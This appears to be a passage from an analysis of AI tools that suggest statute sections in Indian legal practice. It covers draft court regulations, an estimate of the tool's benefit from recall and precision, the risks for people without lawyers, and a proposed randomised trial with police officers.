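India's draft regulations presume in favour of responsible adoption and require written reasons for refusing a tool. According to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, lawyers may use AI for pleadings if they tell the court, which at least gives the judge a reason to look more closely. The presumption seems reasonable for translation and scheduling. For choosing charges, it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the vendor has the data and the accused is harmed by a mistake.

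There is still little evidence of benefit. The time saving reported from Andhra Pradesh comes from a module for reviewing files, not from the one that supplies statute sections. Tests of models alone show what a tool might add, but none of the studies discussed here compares lawyers with and without a statute tool.

A rough calculation suggests that the benefit could be real. Where 100 sections apply, a tool with 80% recall and 50% precision, within the range of the commercial models in the Thai test, would list 80 correct sections and 80 wrong ones. If a lawyer has already found 80 of the 100 unaided, and the tool's misses are unrelated to the lawyer's, the list would include 16 of the 20 sections the lawyer missed. The lawyer would have 96 new suggestions to read, of which one in six is correct. At a minute per suggestion, each recovered section would take six minutes.

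Six minutes is very little for a charge that could otherwise stay missing for years. If the tool mostly repeats what the lawyer already knows and adds only four correct sections, the time for each rises to 21 minutes, which may still be worthwhile in a murder case but not in a minor assault. Both figures depend on the lawyer recognising a correct section on seeing it. Recognising a section is easier than thinking of it unaided, which is why a tool can help most as a second list alongside the lawyer's own.

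The calculation doesn't apply to people without lawyers. A tenant or an accused person who asks a chatbot has no first list to compare with the answer and usually can't judge whether a section fits. Their choice is between an unreliable answer and none, and no qualified reviewer checks the answer before an error affects them.

A trial could replace these assumptions with measurements. Police could randomly assign real complaints to three groups of officers. One group would work without the tool, one would see the tool's list first, and one would write its own list before seeing the tool's. Experts would label all the complaints without knowing which group had handled them. Researchers should report missed sections, extra sections and minutes per case for each group. A senior officer outside the trial would have to approve every list before anyone used it for an arrest.
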